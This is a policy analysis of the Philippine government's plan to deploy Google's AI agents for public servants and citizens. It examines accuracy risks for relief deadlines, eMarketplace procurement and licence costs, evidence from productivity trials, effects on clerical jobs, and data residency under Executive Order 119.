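The case for the plan is strong. The government writes in formal English, which many people in the Philippines may read slowly or not at all. To get help, they often have to take a day off work and wait in a long queue, or ask a neighbour or a Facebook group, whose advice can also be wrong. An assistant that explains a form in Cebuano in the evening could save someone a day's wages, even if it makes some mistakes. A voice option would also help people who have trouble reading any language. DICT estimates that eGovPH reaches about 75% of Filipino adults, according to BitPinas, so the government wouldn't have to persuade most people to install a new app.

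The people who would gain the most are also the least able to catch an error. Citations are the main check on a grounded answer in an office, where a building official can open the cited application and compare it with the app's answer. They offer almost no protection to a woman who asked by voice because she can't read the English guideline they link to.

Some mistakes also do much more harm than others. A wrong opening hour usually means a wasted trip, but a wrong relief deadline can make a family lose its aid just after its home has been damaged, and the family may never learn that the agent was the reason. An average error rate counts both mistakes equally, so DICT would need to measure answers about money and deadlines separately.

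Relief questions also come all at once, and eGovPH has had trouble with sudden demand. In April 2026, even without a typhoon, the app worked only intermittently for almost two days. David Almirol, DICT's undersecretary for e-government, blamed a surge in users and limited cloud resources, according to Manila Bulletin's *User surge* (2026). PhilSTAR Life reported that senators heard several government platforms had gone offline because they lacked server capacity and the money to expand it. After a typhoon, demand would be higher and the mobile network might also be down, so people would still need printed notices and staff at the town hall.

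This evidence suggests that DICT should be much more willing to let an agent explain how to register a food stall than to let it tell people whether they can still claim relief. It is not a good reason to withhold the service altogether.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

There is little evidence for any of them. MyGOV carries a beta label and a warning to verify its answers with official sources, but SoyaCincau still got a wrong name from it. The warning is accurate, but it leaves the checking to users, and those in the Philippines may be unable to do it.

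Sending people to an official source when the agent lacks an answer looks more promising, and MyGOV did this twice. A caller who can't read the source would need a phone number answered by someone who speaks their language, but DICT and Google Cloud didn't mention one in June. For relief deadlines, it would also be safer to have staff enter each town's date in a database and have the agent read it out unchanged. The language model would then only have to understand the question, and it couldn't take last year's date from an old notice.

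DICT would learn more from testing the whole chain, from spoken question to spoken answer, than from any of the benchmarks. Native speakers could record 200 realistic questions in each language on ordinary phones, and officials who know the rules could mark the spoken answers. If 10% were wrong, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether a language is ready. Ten languages would take 2,000 recordings, a modest amount of work for a service with 10 million users. DICT could open the service in each language as that language passes.

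The US government has taken a more cautious approach with a similar product, America.gov, which launched in September 2026 with Google as a technology partner. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and accepts voice input. Oberoi (2026) reported in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that the service only provides information for now, with forms, applications and renewals planned from 2027. This limit keeps a misunderstood question from leading to a wrong application, though it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

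DICT seems to be moving faster. The June examples were all requests for information, but three months later DICT launched features meant to automate transactions, in an app people already use to apply for financial aid and medical subsidies. If the assistant can fill in or submit those applications, a dropped place name could put a family's claim in the wrong town's queue, and DICT should test for that before it adds more languages.

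## What will the tools cost, and what might they save?

DICT and Google Cloud published no prices in June, so any estimate has to start from what other buyers pay for similar software. At a UK list price for Google Workspace, a newly hired Philippine professional would need to save about 27 minutes every working day to cover a licence. A typical British civil servant would need to save less than four minutes, because British pay is several times higher. A large volume discount could bring the Philippine figure below ten minutes, so the price PS-DBM negotiates matters at least as much as the software's quality.

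### How an agency places an order

PS-DBM launched the eMarketplace on 13 December 2024, with motor vehicles as the first product, although Google Cloud dated the launch to early 2026. PS-DBM added Google's software in December 2025 and promoted it to procurement officers at an event on 10 March 2026 (PS-DBM, 2026). The site also runs on Google Cloud's infrastructure.

The law steers agencies towards this site. The New Government Procurement Act (Congress of the Philippines, *Republic Act No. 12009*, 2024) requires national agencies and local governments to buy "common-use supplies", which are items that offices need repeatedly, through the government's electronic procurement system. Software licences have counted as common-use supplies since 2019, but agencies had to order them manually until Google's licences appeared on the eMarketplace.

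A Philippine reseller, MaroonStudios, fills the orders instead of Google. On 25 May 2026, it signed a further agreement with PS-DBM to add Google Cloud Platform, the computing services that developers rent to run their own software. The reseller's sponsored press release, *MaroonStudios signs agreement with PS-DBM, enabling addition of Google Cloud Platform* (2026), lists Gemini Enterprise, Google Workspace, security software and tools for managing Chrome devices among the products on sale.

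A city that wants 200 Gemini Enterprise licences first adds them to its annual plan for common-use supplies. PS-DBM's *How to Purchase Software and Licenses Through the eMarketplace for Bulk Orders* (2026) tells agencies to classify the purchase as "Negotiated Procurement–Agency to Agency". The city is legally buying from PS-DBM, another government body, so it doesn't have to hold its own bidding.

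The Government Procurement Policy Board's *Guidelines for the Implementation of the Philippine Government Electronic Procurement System* (2025) sets out the remaining steps for eMarketplace purchases. The city's authorised buyer selects the licences and pays from an electronic wallet or with a government purchase card. PS-DBM checks the paperwork within three calendar days and confirms the order, and the money leaves the wallet. The reseller delivers, the city tests what it has received, and PS-DBM then pays the reseller. A late reseller loses 0.1% of the price of the undelivered items for each day of delay.

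This should be much quicker than a public bidding, but the rules suit goods that an office can unpack and check. The city has three calendar days to inspect and test its purchase. That is enough time to confirm that 200 accounts open, but not to find out whether the app misses a tenth of the pending permit applications. Once PS-DBM has confirmed the order, the city can ask to cancel only if the supplier fails to deliver on time or fails to replace a faulty item. It can't ask to cancel just because staff have stopped using the app. A city that is unsure would do better to order 20 licences first.

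The Act also helps explain how a "multi-year" programme can exist without a published total. A national agency that wants a multi-year contract must first get authority from the Department of Budget and Management, and that authority has to state the full project cost. An agency that buys one-year licences and renews them doesn't need this authority. The government can then stop each year, but the public doesn't get the one document that would show the total cost.

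### What does a licence cost?

At the March event, budget undersecretary Maria Francesca Del Rosario called the eMarketplace's prices "the cheapest possible cost that we can get". In April 2025, the newspaper BusinessWorld reported an official's claim that common-use supplies on the platform cost 30–40% less than market prices (Inosante, 2025). Google's software was not yet on the site, so the claim is weak evidence about the price of AI licences. PS-DBM (2026) advertises savings of up to 30% for agencies that commit to a year of Google's cloud computing. This discount would apply to services like the ones DICT needs for its citizen agents, not to office licences.

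Software prices have since come down. PS-DBM (2026) announced in an advisory that it had negotiated bigger discounts with "the merchant", and that the savings grow with the volume purchased. The advisory contains no figures and refers agencies to a separate price list. Other public prices give a rough idea of the range.

| Product | Price per user per year | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace, mostly the basic edition, for a Philippine agency | about ₱5,400 | Budget ceiling, March 2025 |
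| Google Workspace Business Standard, UK | £141.60 (₱11,300) | List price |
| Google Workspace Enterprise Standard, UK | £271.20 (₱21,700) | List price |
| The same edition, UK, above 100,000 users | £94.25 (₱7,500) | Volume price from an older list |
| Gemini Enterprise, Standard edition | from $360 (₱21,600) | Google's list price at launch, October 2025 |

The peso figures use round rates of ₱80 to the pound and ₱60 to the dollar.

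The Philippine figure comes from the Philippine Information Agency's *Procurement of One (1) Lot Google Workspace* (2025), which set a ceiling of ₱1,876,200 for 350 one-year licences. Of these, 300 were for Business Starter, the basic edition, and the other 50 were for a much more expensive edition, so the average doesn't show the price of either. The agency may also have paid less than its ceiling.

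The UK list prices come from a reseller's entry in *G-Cloud 15* (2026) on Digital Marketplace, the British government's online catalogue of cloud services. The reseller also lists a much cheaper Workspace edition for frontline workers, at £50.40 a year. This could suit many municipal employees, who need email and a shared calendar more than advanced office tools.

In an older price list from Digital Marketplace (2025), Enterprise Standard ordinarily cost £230.40 per user a year. The price fell to £188.51 for orders of 300 to 2,000 users and to £94.25, a 59% discount, for orders above 100,000. If the Philippine discounts work in a similar way, a thousand agencies ordering 200 licences each would get no discount, while a single order for all 200,000 would get the biggest. PS-DBM's advisory doesn't make clear whether PS-DBM adds agencies' orders together.

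The Procurement Act lets agencies pool their requirements. New Zealand already does something similar through its *Google Cloud Framework Agreement*, which treats the country's agencies as a single customer, with negotiated discounts and standard terms for cloud services and Workspace. DICT could ask for the same. 200,000 Workspace licences would cost about ₱4.3 billion a year at the UK list price, or about ₱1.5 billion at the large-volume price.

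The United States got a far lower price, at least for now. According to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026), Google charged each federal agency $0.47 for a year of Gemini for Government, its AI package for the public sector. The deal expired in mid-November 2026, and Google extended it until 28 February 2027, the second extension since September. Google clearly isn't covering its costs at that price, and presumably expects agencies to pay much more once their staff are used to the product. A Philippine negotiator could cite the American price, but should also ask for the price in years two and three.

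Besides licences, cities may have to pay to digitise paper files, build connectors and train staff. Cloud providers usually charge by use for agents that answer citizens' questions, so that bill would probably peak after a typhoon, when the government has many other things to pay for.

### Dependence on one supplier

A small municipality has no bargaining power against Google, and its procurement officer may never have bought AI software, but PS-DBM can negotiate for everyone. Its executive director, Genmaries Entredicho-Caong, said in March that the Google listing streamlines purchases, leaves an audit trail and "fosters greater competition". The first two claims are plausible, and PS-DBM did later negotiate lower prices. The claim about competition is harder to accept while only one merchant seems to supply the software.

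Central purchasing also spreads mistakes, because a bad choice in a national catalogue affects every office that orders from it. Manila Bulletin's *DBM bringing laptops back to gov't e-marketplace* (2026) reported that the budget department had suspended laptop sales after a scandal over the price and specifications of equipment for public schools, and that it planned to bring laptops back with better specifications. A weak specification may be less obvious in an AI product than in a slow laptop, because a missing record doesn't show on the screen.

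Google has rivals in the Philippine government, though mostly outside the eMarketplace. DepEd's *Procurement of Microsoft Defender for Office, Copilot, Power BI, Power Apps License* (2025) records that the education department awarded SoftwareOne Philippines a contract for a package that includes Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The ₱217.1 million budget also covered security and data analysis tools, so it doesn't show what Copilot cost. Amazon Web Services met PS-DBM in April to discuss selling its cloud services on the eMarketplace (PS-DBM, 2026). A listing would give DICT another place to run citizen agents, but PS-DBM doesn't appear to have announced a rival to the Gemini Enterprise app.

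Under the GPPB's guidelines, an agency can still buy another product elsewhere if the listed one doesn't meet its needs, or if its bids and awards committee decides that another source is more efficient, practical or economical. The office that wants the other product has to give the committee written reasons, so a busy procurement officer will often choose the listed product to avoid having to justify the choice.

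The Professional Regulation Commission planned to buy office software with a meeting application on its own because PS-DBM no longer offered it through the central catalogue, according to the commission's *Updated APP Version No. 2*. The budget was ₱1.92 million, just under the ₱2 million limit for the simplified method the commission planned to use. Agencies that rely on the eMarketplace depend on PS-DBM's choices as well as Google's.

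To prevent favouritism towards one company, the Procurement Act normally bars agencies from naming a brand in their specifications. They can name one if the new product needs to be compatible with equipment or software they already have. An agency that has connected its records to Gemini Enterprise and built 40 agents in it would have a good compatibility argument for buying Google again. The exception is sensible in each case, but repeated use over several years could leave the rule with very little effect.

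Renewal dates can leave an agency no time to move its staff to a different system, whatever the bids look like. The Office of the Solicitor General met with bidders on 5 January in a repeated bidding for one-year Microsoft subscriptions. Its *Supplemental Bid Bulletin No. 2026-01-002* (2026) required delivery before the existing subscription's anniversary on 1 February, less than four weeks later.

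The option to leave early also costs more. In the 2026 UK list, Enterprise Standard costs £27.10 a month without a yearly commitment, about 20% more than the annual price. That premium may be worth paying in an agency's first year with the software. Agencies that stay may also face price increases. The annual price is 18% higher in the newer UK list than in the older one, though the lists may come from different resellers.

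Data is easier to move out of Google's system than agents are. A reseller's entry on Digital Marketplace describes a tool that exports an organisation's emails, files and calendars. A large export can take up to 14 days, and the tool is typically available once every 30 days. Staff can copy an agent's written instructions into a rival product, but someone would have to rebuild the connectors, permissions and scheduled workflows and test everything again.

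As an inexpensive precaution, an agency could keep its agents' instructions and a set of test questions with known answers in its own files. It could then test a competitor's product on those questions before each renewal. Even if the agency never switches, a credible threat to leave should help it negotiate a lower price.

### What did trials in government find?

In the best-known trial, the UK's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations between 30 September and 31 December 2024. Copilot can search work files, summarise meetings and draft documents, so it resembles the simpler functions of the Gemini Enterprise app. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot, according to findings the service published in June 2025.

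The 26 minutes are the users' own estimates. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without a tool, particularly if they enjoy using it. The study also had no comparison group of similar staff without Copilot. In a Pennsylvania state government pilot of ChatGPT, 175 employees reported saving much more time, 95 minutes on the days they used it. The difference probably has more to do with who took part and how the surveys worded the question than with the two products.

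The UK's Department for Business and Trade did a closer study, using diaries, interviews and observed tasks as well as surveys. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences from October to December 2024, mainly to volunteers. Users saved time on summarising meetings and drafting text, but analysing data in Excel took them longer and produced worse results. The evaluation, published in August 2025, found that 72% of users were satisfied, but found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive.

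Copilot may still have had an effect, since three months is short and the output of officials who write policy advice is hard to measure. But the department had happy users and believable time savings on some tasks, with no visible gain in the work as a whole. The same could easily happen in Manila. Someone who finishes a memo 20 minutes early may check another file, answer email more carefully or take a longer break, and only some of this benefits citizens.

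People can even report that a tool saved them time when it slowed them down. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is no guide to today's software. But the fact that the developers misjudged their speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

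A larger randomised study outside government was more encouraging. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, 2025) followed about 7,000 office workers, half of whom received Copilot by lottery. Software logs showed that workers with access spent about 1.3 hours a week less on email, or 16 minutes a day, and finished documents moderately faster. Time in meetings didn't change significantly. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment and software logs are much less open to wishful thinking than survey answers.

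Even this study measured hours and documents, not the value of the work. But a building office's output is easy to count. The number of permits it decides each month and how long each applicant waits would show whether the time saved benefits the public.

All these trials used tools from 2024 or early 2025. Today's agents can take over whole tasks that Copilot could only help with, so the potential savings are larger, but staff also have more to check.

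### How many minutes would pay for a licence?

A licence pays for itself if the time it saves is worth at least its price. The break-even point is the number of minutes that each licence has to save per working day:

minutes per day = annual licence price ÷ (working days × pay per minute)

Under the government salary schedule in Executive Order 64 of 2024, salary grade 11, an entry grade for many professional jobs, pays about ₱31,700 a month in 2026, or ₱380,400 a year. With 220 working days of eight hours, that comes to about ₱3.60 a minute. At the UK list price of £271.20 (₱21,700) a year, an employee at this grade would need to save about 27 minutes each working day for the time saved to match the price (21,700 ÷ (220 × 3.60)).

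On the same assumptions, a British civil servant on £36,000 a year, close to the median, earns about 34 pence a minute and would need to save 3.6 minutes to cover the cost of the same licence. A Philippine clerk on an assumed ₱18,000 a month would need to save 48 minutes.

| Annual price of a licence | Philippine professional, ₱31,700 a month | Philippine clerk, ₱18,000 a month | UK civil servant, £36,000 a year |
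|---|---|---|---|
| £271.20, UK list price | 27 minutes | 48 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| £94.25, UK price above 100,000 users | 10 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| ₱5,400, Philippine agency's budget ceiling | 7 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

The first two prices are for Workspace Enterprise Standard, and the last is for a mix of mostly basic Workspace licences. The Gemini Enterprise app launched at almost the same price as the first, so the top row is also a fair guide to the app at list price. An agency that paid list price for both products would need each professional to save about 55 minutes a day to cover the cost.

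Lower pay raises the threshold because software prices don't fall as much as local wages do. A British department can buy Copilot for everyone, get a disappointing result and still gain more than it spends. If the 26 minutes saved in the UK trial were accurate and the same in the Philippines, an agency there paying list price would lose slightly on a new professional and badly on a clerk. With the large-volume discount, it would gain on both.

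The table leaves out some things that would strengthen the case for the tools. Government employees in the Philippines receive two extra months' pay a year as bonuses, which would lower the 27 minutes to about 23. Senior staff earn more, so they need to save less time to cover the cost of a licence. Salaries also don't measure the value of faster service to the public. If a permit search saves an official five minutes and lets a family start building a week earlier, most of the benefit goes to the family.

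Training and checking also make the target harder to meet. Two days of training take 960 minutes, which adds more than four minutes a day to the first year's target. Time spent checking an agent's work must be subtracted from the time it saves. If an agent drafts a letter 20 minutes faster but the draft takes 12 minutes to review, the net saving is eight minutes.

Unused licences probably matter most. The break-even figure is an average over all licence holders, including those who never open the app. If only one in three uses it, each user has to save 82 minutes a day at list price instead of 27, which few people could manage. An agency with 500 staff would do better to license only the 50 who search records all day, which puts its interests somewhat at odds with DICT's goal of 200,000 users.

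Saving officials' time does not reduce government spending, because their salaries stay the same. The government benefits only if they use that time for useful work.

### Could DICT's measures show a gain?

DICT said it would track frequency of use, productivity gains, cost savings and user satisfaction to "ensure tangible return on investment". None of these would show a return without more detail on how DICT measures them.

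Frequency of use is the easiest measure to collect, since the software logs it, and it helps identify idle licences. But staff may also use an app often because their manager told them to, or because its first answer was wrong and they had to ask again.

High user satisfaction doesn't show that a tool makes staff more productive. In the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation, most users liked Copilot, but the evaluators couldn't find a gain in productivity. A tool that makes a dull job more pleasant may still be worth something, particularly if it helps an office keep its staff, but DICT shouldn't count that as faster service.

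"Cost savings" can mean discounts on the tools or lower spending elsewhere. Will reports that the US government credits its central technology deals with nearly $1.7 billion in savings, $1.4 billion of it from AI tools for about 3.5 million employees. That is $400 per employee, close to a year's list price for an AI licence, so the figure may be mostly discounts on software that many agencies would never have bought at full price. DICT could report a large saving in the same way on the day it signs the orders. Lower spending on overtime, printing or outside contractors would be much better evidence that the tools save money.

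DICT hasn't defined productivity gains, which are the measure that matters. For a building office, it could measure how many applications each employee decides per month, how many days applicants wait, and what share of decisions a second official finds wrong. The error rate is necessary because an office can speed up by checking less.

Even good measures can mislead if DICT only compares offices before and after they get the app. Permit applications rise and fall with the season, and a city might hire two more clerks in the month it gets the app. Comparing offices that have the app with those that don't is no better, because the best-run offices will probably sign up first and would look more productive even if the app did nothing.

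DICT could avoid both problems by staggering the rollout, which it more or less has to do anyway. Suppose 160 city building offices want the app. DICT records their output for three months, then draws lots to decide which half gets the app in January and which half gets it in July. Because the groups are chosen by chance and face the same holidays, storms and rule changes, any clear difference between them from January to June is likely to be the app's effect. The second group waits only six months longer than the first.

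DICT should compare all the offices in each lottery group, including those that received the app and barely used it. Leaving those out would bring back the bias that the lottery removes, since offices that persist with new software are probably better managed. It would also overstate what the government gets for its money, which pays for the unused licences too.

The number of offices matters more than the number of employees, since people in the same office share a manager, a workload and a filing system. If output per employee still varies by about 12% between offices after DICT adjusts for their past performance, 80 offices in each group would probably be enough to detect a gain of about 5%, or roughly 26 minutes in an eight-hour day. With only 20 offices in each group, DICT would probably miss any gain smaller than about 11% and might wrongly conclude that the app doesn't work.

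Local governments buy their own software, so DICT can't tell them when to start, but it could offer to pay for the first year and use the lottery to decide who goes first. At the large-volume price, 20 licences in each of the first 80 offices would cost about ₱12 million a year, while a national rollout could cost billions. DICT would learn which kinds of office benefit before it committed the rest of the money.

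### What might happen to clerical jobs?

DICT and Google Cloud presented the tools as help for public servants and didn't mention cutting jobs. But Elizabeth King, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a policy conference in September 2026 that the jobs most vulnerable to AI are clerical support jobs, the kind the Philippines has been investing in. Her remarks, reported in Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026), were about the whole country, not government offices.

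Any job losses should come more slowly in government than in a private company, because permanent civil servants have strong protection against dismissal and a department can't easily abolish their posts. But public offices also employ hundreds of thousands of people on job orders and short service contracts, many of them in clerical work, and an agency could choose not to renew those contracts. If AI reduces clerical employment in government, these workers will probably be affected first, and the losses may be hard to see because nobody has to announce a layoff.

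Low pay helps protect clerks' jobs, at least for now. At list price, a licence costs about 10% of the annual pay of a clerk on ₱18,000 a month. An agency with ten such clerks would have to do without one of them to pay for licences for the other nine. At the large-volume price, it would need to save only about a third as much, and the prices of AI services have been falling quickly.

DICT will have to settle a conflict between faster service and cash savings. If every employee stays and uses the saved time to serve people faster, the programme may succeed but will save little cash. Much of any large saving that DICT promises the budget department will have to come from the payroll. Staff who suspect payroll cuts will have little reason to report honestly how much time the app saves them, which is another reason to count permits instead of asking staff.

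Clerks also do work that a task list leaves out. A permit clerk may know which form people often fill in wrongly, and can tell when an applicant can't read it. An office that replaces her with an app might process complete applications faster but receive more incomplete ones. A trial that measures only the time from a complete application to a decision would count this as an improvement, so DICT should measure from the applicant's first visit.

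## Where may the government data be stored, and who can demand it?

Philippine agencies may keep most of their records on Google's servers abroad if they encrypt the records and manage the risks. Executive Order 119 (EO 119), which Marcos signed on 13 July 2026, three weeks after the Google announcement, requires only the more sensitive classes of data to be stored on Philippine territory. Because Google is an American company, US authorities can require it to hand over data wherever it is stored, including on servers in Manila.

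### What EO 119 requires

Malacañan Palace's *Executive Order No. 119* (2026) updates the Palace's 1964 circular, *Security of Classified Matter in Government Departments & Instrumentalities*, which ranked sensitive government papers as Top Secret, Secret, Confidential or Restricted. The order keeps those four classes, adds Open Access for everything else and sets storage rules for them. A data residency requirement is a rule that keeps data within a given territory.

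| Class | What a leak could do | Where an agency may store the data |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage to the nation | In the Philippines, or in a place under its jurisdiction such as an embassy |
| Secret | Endanger national security or seriously injure the nation's interests | The same |
| Confidential | Harm government interests, embarrass an agency or cause an individual "unwarranted injury" | The same, unless an oversight committee approves storage or processing abroad |
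| Restricted | Less than the above, but the data still needs protection | On a secure cloud platform, with encryption and other safeguards |
| Open Access | No harm to national security | On a secure cloud platform anywhere, with the same safeguards |

The copy of the order on Lawphil, a free database of Philippine law, omits Secret data from the clause that keeps data in the country, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. The clause names only Top Secret data. Read literally, it would let Secret records be stored anywhere as "all other government data", while less sensitive Confidential records would have to stay in the country. The same copy gives both July and May as the signing date, and its timetable treats Top Secret and Secret data together. *Philippines Data Residency* (Digital Edge, 2026), a data-centre operator's explainer that refers readers to the Official Gazette, includes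 both classes in the rule, as does *PBBM modernizes outdated gov't data classification framework* (Campued, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster.

The order probably lets agencies store Restricted data abroad, because it sets an explicit territorial limit for the higher classes and none for Restricted data. This is less certain than for Open Access data, which agencies may put on a secure cloud "irrespective of the physical location". The clause on Restricted data lacks those words, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that the data must stay in the Philippines. An agency about to connect thousands of Restricted files to Google would still want written confirmation that storage abroad is allowed.

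An agency that hires a cloud provider remains responsible for the security of its data and must include suitable safeguards in the contract. Officials who fail to comply risk disciplinary action. Small offices that order through the eMarketplace can hardly negotiate these safeguards themselves, so PS-DBM could negotiate one set of data clauses for all of them, as it did with discounts.

The order also creates the Joint Oversight Committee for Data Classification, which issues the detailed rules and decides whether Confidential data may leave the country. DICT co-chairs it with the National Security Council. DICT would help decide whether agencies may send Confidential files to Google's servers while trying to get 200,000 public servants to use Google's tools. The six other members, including the privacy regulator, provide some check on that conflict of interest. The committee is required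 to meet only once a quarter, so an approval could take months.

### Three records and their classes

The agency that created a record decides its class by assessing the harm that a leak, alteration or loss could cause. It can't choose the strictest class just to be safe, because the order prohibits overclassification.

A published schedule of permit fees is Open Access data, so an agency may store it on any secure cloud in the world. Security still matters, mainly to stop someone from changing the listed fees.

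A permit application is much harder to classify. It contains a name and address, and often an identity or tax number. Jur.ph's *Implementing Rules and Regulations of the Data Privacy Act of 2012*, a summary of the privacy rules, counts government-issued identifiers as sensitive personal information. But EO 119 reserves its four protected classes for matters that need protection "in the interest of national security", and an application to extend a house does not involve national security. On this reading, the application is Open Access data, so an agency may store it anywhere, though privacy law still prevents it from publishing the application freely.

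An official could just as easily cite "unwarranted injury to an individual", classify the application as Confidential and keep it in the country. Many agencies will probably choose Restricted as a compromise. The choice can determine whether an office may use an AI app hosted abroad. It would be sensible for the committee to publish classifications for common records instead of leaving each office to work them out.

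To classify a policy brief as Confidential under the order, an agency has to assess the risk and record the legal basis in a registry that DICT is to build. A brief on how much the government would pay for imported fertiliser could help a foreign supplier, so it probably belongs in that class. The agency then has to keep it in the Philippines unless the committee approves an exception. A brief that only summarises public prices could be Open Access, even if someone marked it "confidential" because they preferred not to circulate it.

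EO 119 binds national agencies, state-owned companies and state universities, but local governments are only "encouraged" to adopt it. The city in Google's permit example could therefore store its permit files on foreign servers without classifying them. If those files pass through a national system such as eGovPH, however, the order probably applies, because it covers data that national agencies process as well as data they own.

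### What happens when an agent combines them?

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to compare public fertiliser prices with the figures in a Confidential brief. The order tells agencies to classify data by the highest risk it carries, so an answer that reveals the brief's figures should also be Confidential, even if most of it comes from public websites. The analyst may not realise this when pasting the answer into an email, and software can give a warning only if someone has labelled the brief.

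The agent may also leave copies of data in the search index, the conversation history and the log of its steps. Digital Edge warns that keeping the main copy in the country isn't enough if Secret data is also copied to an overseas replica, and says backups and analytics pipelines pose similar risks. An AI search index stored abroad raises the same problem.

Searching records where they are stored creates fewer copies, but it still sends the relevant passages to the language model, which may run in Singapore. The rule for Confidential data covers processing as well as storage, so the agency would need the committee's approval to process that data there, even for a few seconds.

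An agent can also reveal information through its searches. After reading the brief, it might search the web for "urea import subsidy January", and an outsider who saw only those search terms would know what the government is considering. This is another reason to keep Confidential files away from agents that can search the web, even though the analyst would then have to compare the brief with public prices by hand.

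Some records become more sensitive in bulk. One permit application for a phone mast reveals little, whereas a list of every mast, power substation and police station in a province, with floor plans, could help a saboteur. Compiling that list used to take an official weeks, which gave some protection, but an agent might do it in minutes. The order has no specific rule for compilations. Agencies could judge the sensitivity of each collection they connect to an agent by what someone could assemble from it, rather than by its most sensitive file.

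### The rollout and the classification deadlines

EO 119 took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), and its deadlines run from that date.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2026 | The committee's implementing guidelines and DICT's training modules |
| 15 July 2027 | Inventory of government data, staff training and initial classification |
| About December 2027 | DICT's target of more than 200,000 public servants using Google's tools |
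| 15 July 2028 | Full compliance for Top Secret and Secret data |
| 15 July 2029 | Full compliance for all other government data |

If agencies meet the July 2027 deadline, they will have a first classification of their data about five months before the user target is due. But most of the new users would have to start before July 2027 or soon after, and full compliance isn't due until 19 months after the target. An office that connects its shared drive in early 2027 may well be indexing files that nobody has classified.

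The committee doesn't appear to have issued its guidelines by early December 2026. On the day they were due, Marcos signed a separate order on AI governance, EO 131 (Newsbytes.PH, *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy*, 2026). Aguda's departure in October may have contributed to the delay, since DICT heads the committee's secretariat.

Agencies need the guidelines because the order doesn't spell out much of the practical detail, including how to classify data and how to buy a secure private cloud. The US-ASEAN Business Council, a lobby group for American companies, wrote in *The Philippine Government Establishes a New Government Data Classification and Residency Framework* (2026) that the order's effectiveness would depend on the guidelines.

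During the three-year transition, agencies may keep using "existing infrastructure and services" if they take reasonable measures to manage the risks. The Council called this a grace period for incumbent cloud providers. It is less clear whether an AI app bought in 2027 counts as existing. An agency that has used Google Workspace for years could argue that it is only adding a feature, but that feature makes carelessly shared files much easier to find.

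Agencies can continue the rollout while they wait. They can connect published rules, forms and fee schedules now, since their classification is obvious, and add personal files after classifying them. The app would be less useful until then, because the time-consuming searches mostly involve personal files.

### Where does Gemini Enterprise keep the data?

DICT and Google Cloud don't appear to have said publicly where the app will store or process Philippine agencies' data. According to Google's documentation in 2025, administrators could choose the United States, the European Union or a "global" setting that doesn't tie data to one country. Google had no cloud region (a local group of data centres) in the Philippines at the time. Unless Google has since added a Philippine option, an agency that copies its records into the standard app sends them abroad.

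This would be allowed for Open Access data and probably for Restricted data. Confidential data would need the committee's approval, and Secret and Top Secret data would have to stay out of the app.

Google also sells a version of its cloud that can run Gemini models in the customer's own data centre. This could meet the residency rule for sensitive files, but the agency would need suitable hardware and staff to run it. MaroonStudios, the reseller, didn't mention this version when it listed the Google products it sells on the eMarketplace.

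Google Cloud's standard terms bar Google from training its models on a customer's data without the customer's permission or instruction. If Google did train on an agency's files, parts of them could later appear in answers to other people. An agency can't inspect Google's training data to check, but Google has a strong commercial reason to keep the promise, because banks and other governments also rely on it. Before using features still in preview, an agency should check that the same terms apply.

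Google's consumer version of Gemini has different terms, which can allow Google to use conversations to improve its products. If a clerk pastes an applicant's details into a personal account, the agency's contract no longer protects those details. This is a good reason to buy licences, since staff without an approved tool will often use whatever is on their phone.

### Who is accountable when personal data goes abroad?

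As of January 2025, Philippine privacy regulations required local storage only for certain types of government data, according to Baker McKenzie's *Data localization and regulation of non-personal data*. The Data Privacy Act of 2012 doesn't prohibit agencies from sending personal data abroad, but it makes the organisation that controls the data accountable for it, including when another company processes it in another country. EO 119 applies this principle to government data by requiring the controller to guarantee protection comparable to the Act's.

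Suppose a national housing agency puts 10,000 applications in the app, and a badly configured server in Singapore exposes them. The agency wouldn't be excused because Google ran the server or because Singapore has a different privacy law. It would have to show that it had taken proper care, for example through contract terms on security, deletion, subcontractors and prompt notice of a breach. Applicants could complain about the agency to the regulator in Manila without having to pursue Google abroad.

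The regulator is the National Privacy Commission. Its rules cover information systems in both government and the private sector, so the permit office would have the same duties even though EO 119 doesn't bind cities.

The protection depends heavily on enforcement. A Commission official said in Newsbytes.PH's *NPC says Asean can protect cross-border data without common privacy laws* (2026) that Southeast Asian countries can protect data across borders without identical laws, but that shared safeguards need effective enforcement and cooperation between regulators.

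Philippine agencies have trouble with these duties even in their own systems. According to Newsbytes.PH's *NPC flags DICT, PSA, 9 others over missing full data breach reports* (2026), the Commission ordered 11 government bodies to explain why they hadn't submitted full reports on personal data breaches in time. They included DICT and the Philippine Statistics Authority, which both sit on the committee that oversees EO 119. The order isn't a finding of guilt, but an agency that struggles to report a breach in its own systems would probably find it even harder to investigate one in a foreign company's.

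### Can the US government demand the data?

Two days after Marcos signed the order, lawyer Russell Stanley Geronimo cautioned in Newsbytes.PH's *New EO sets gov't data residency rules* (2026) that local storage doesn't necessarily shield government information held by US cloud providers from lawful demands by foreign authorities.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 clarified that American law enforcement can compel providers covered by the Act to produce data wherever they store it (Daskal, 2026, *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*). If Google opened a data centre in Manila, an agency could use it to comply with the residency rule, but US investigators could still demand the data from Google.

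EO 119 declares that all government data remains under Philippine jurisdiction wherever it is stored. This gives the Philippine government a claim over its data in Singapore, but it doesn't remove a US court's power over an American company. If the two countries' demands conflict, Google could be unable to obey both.

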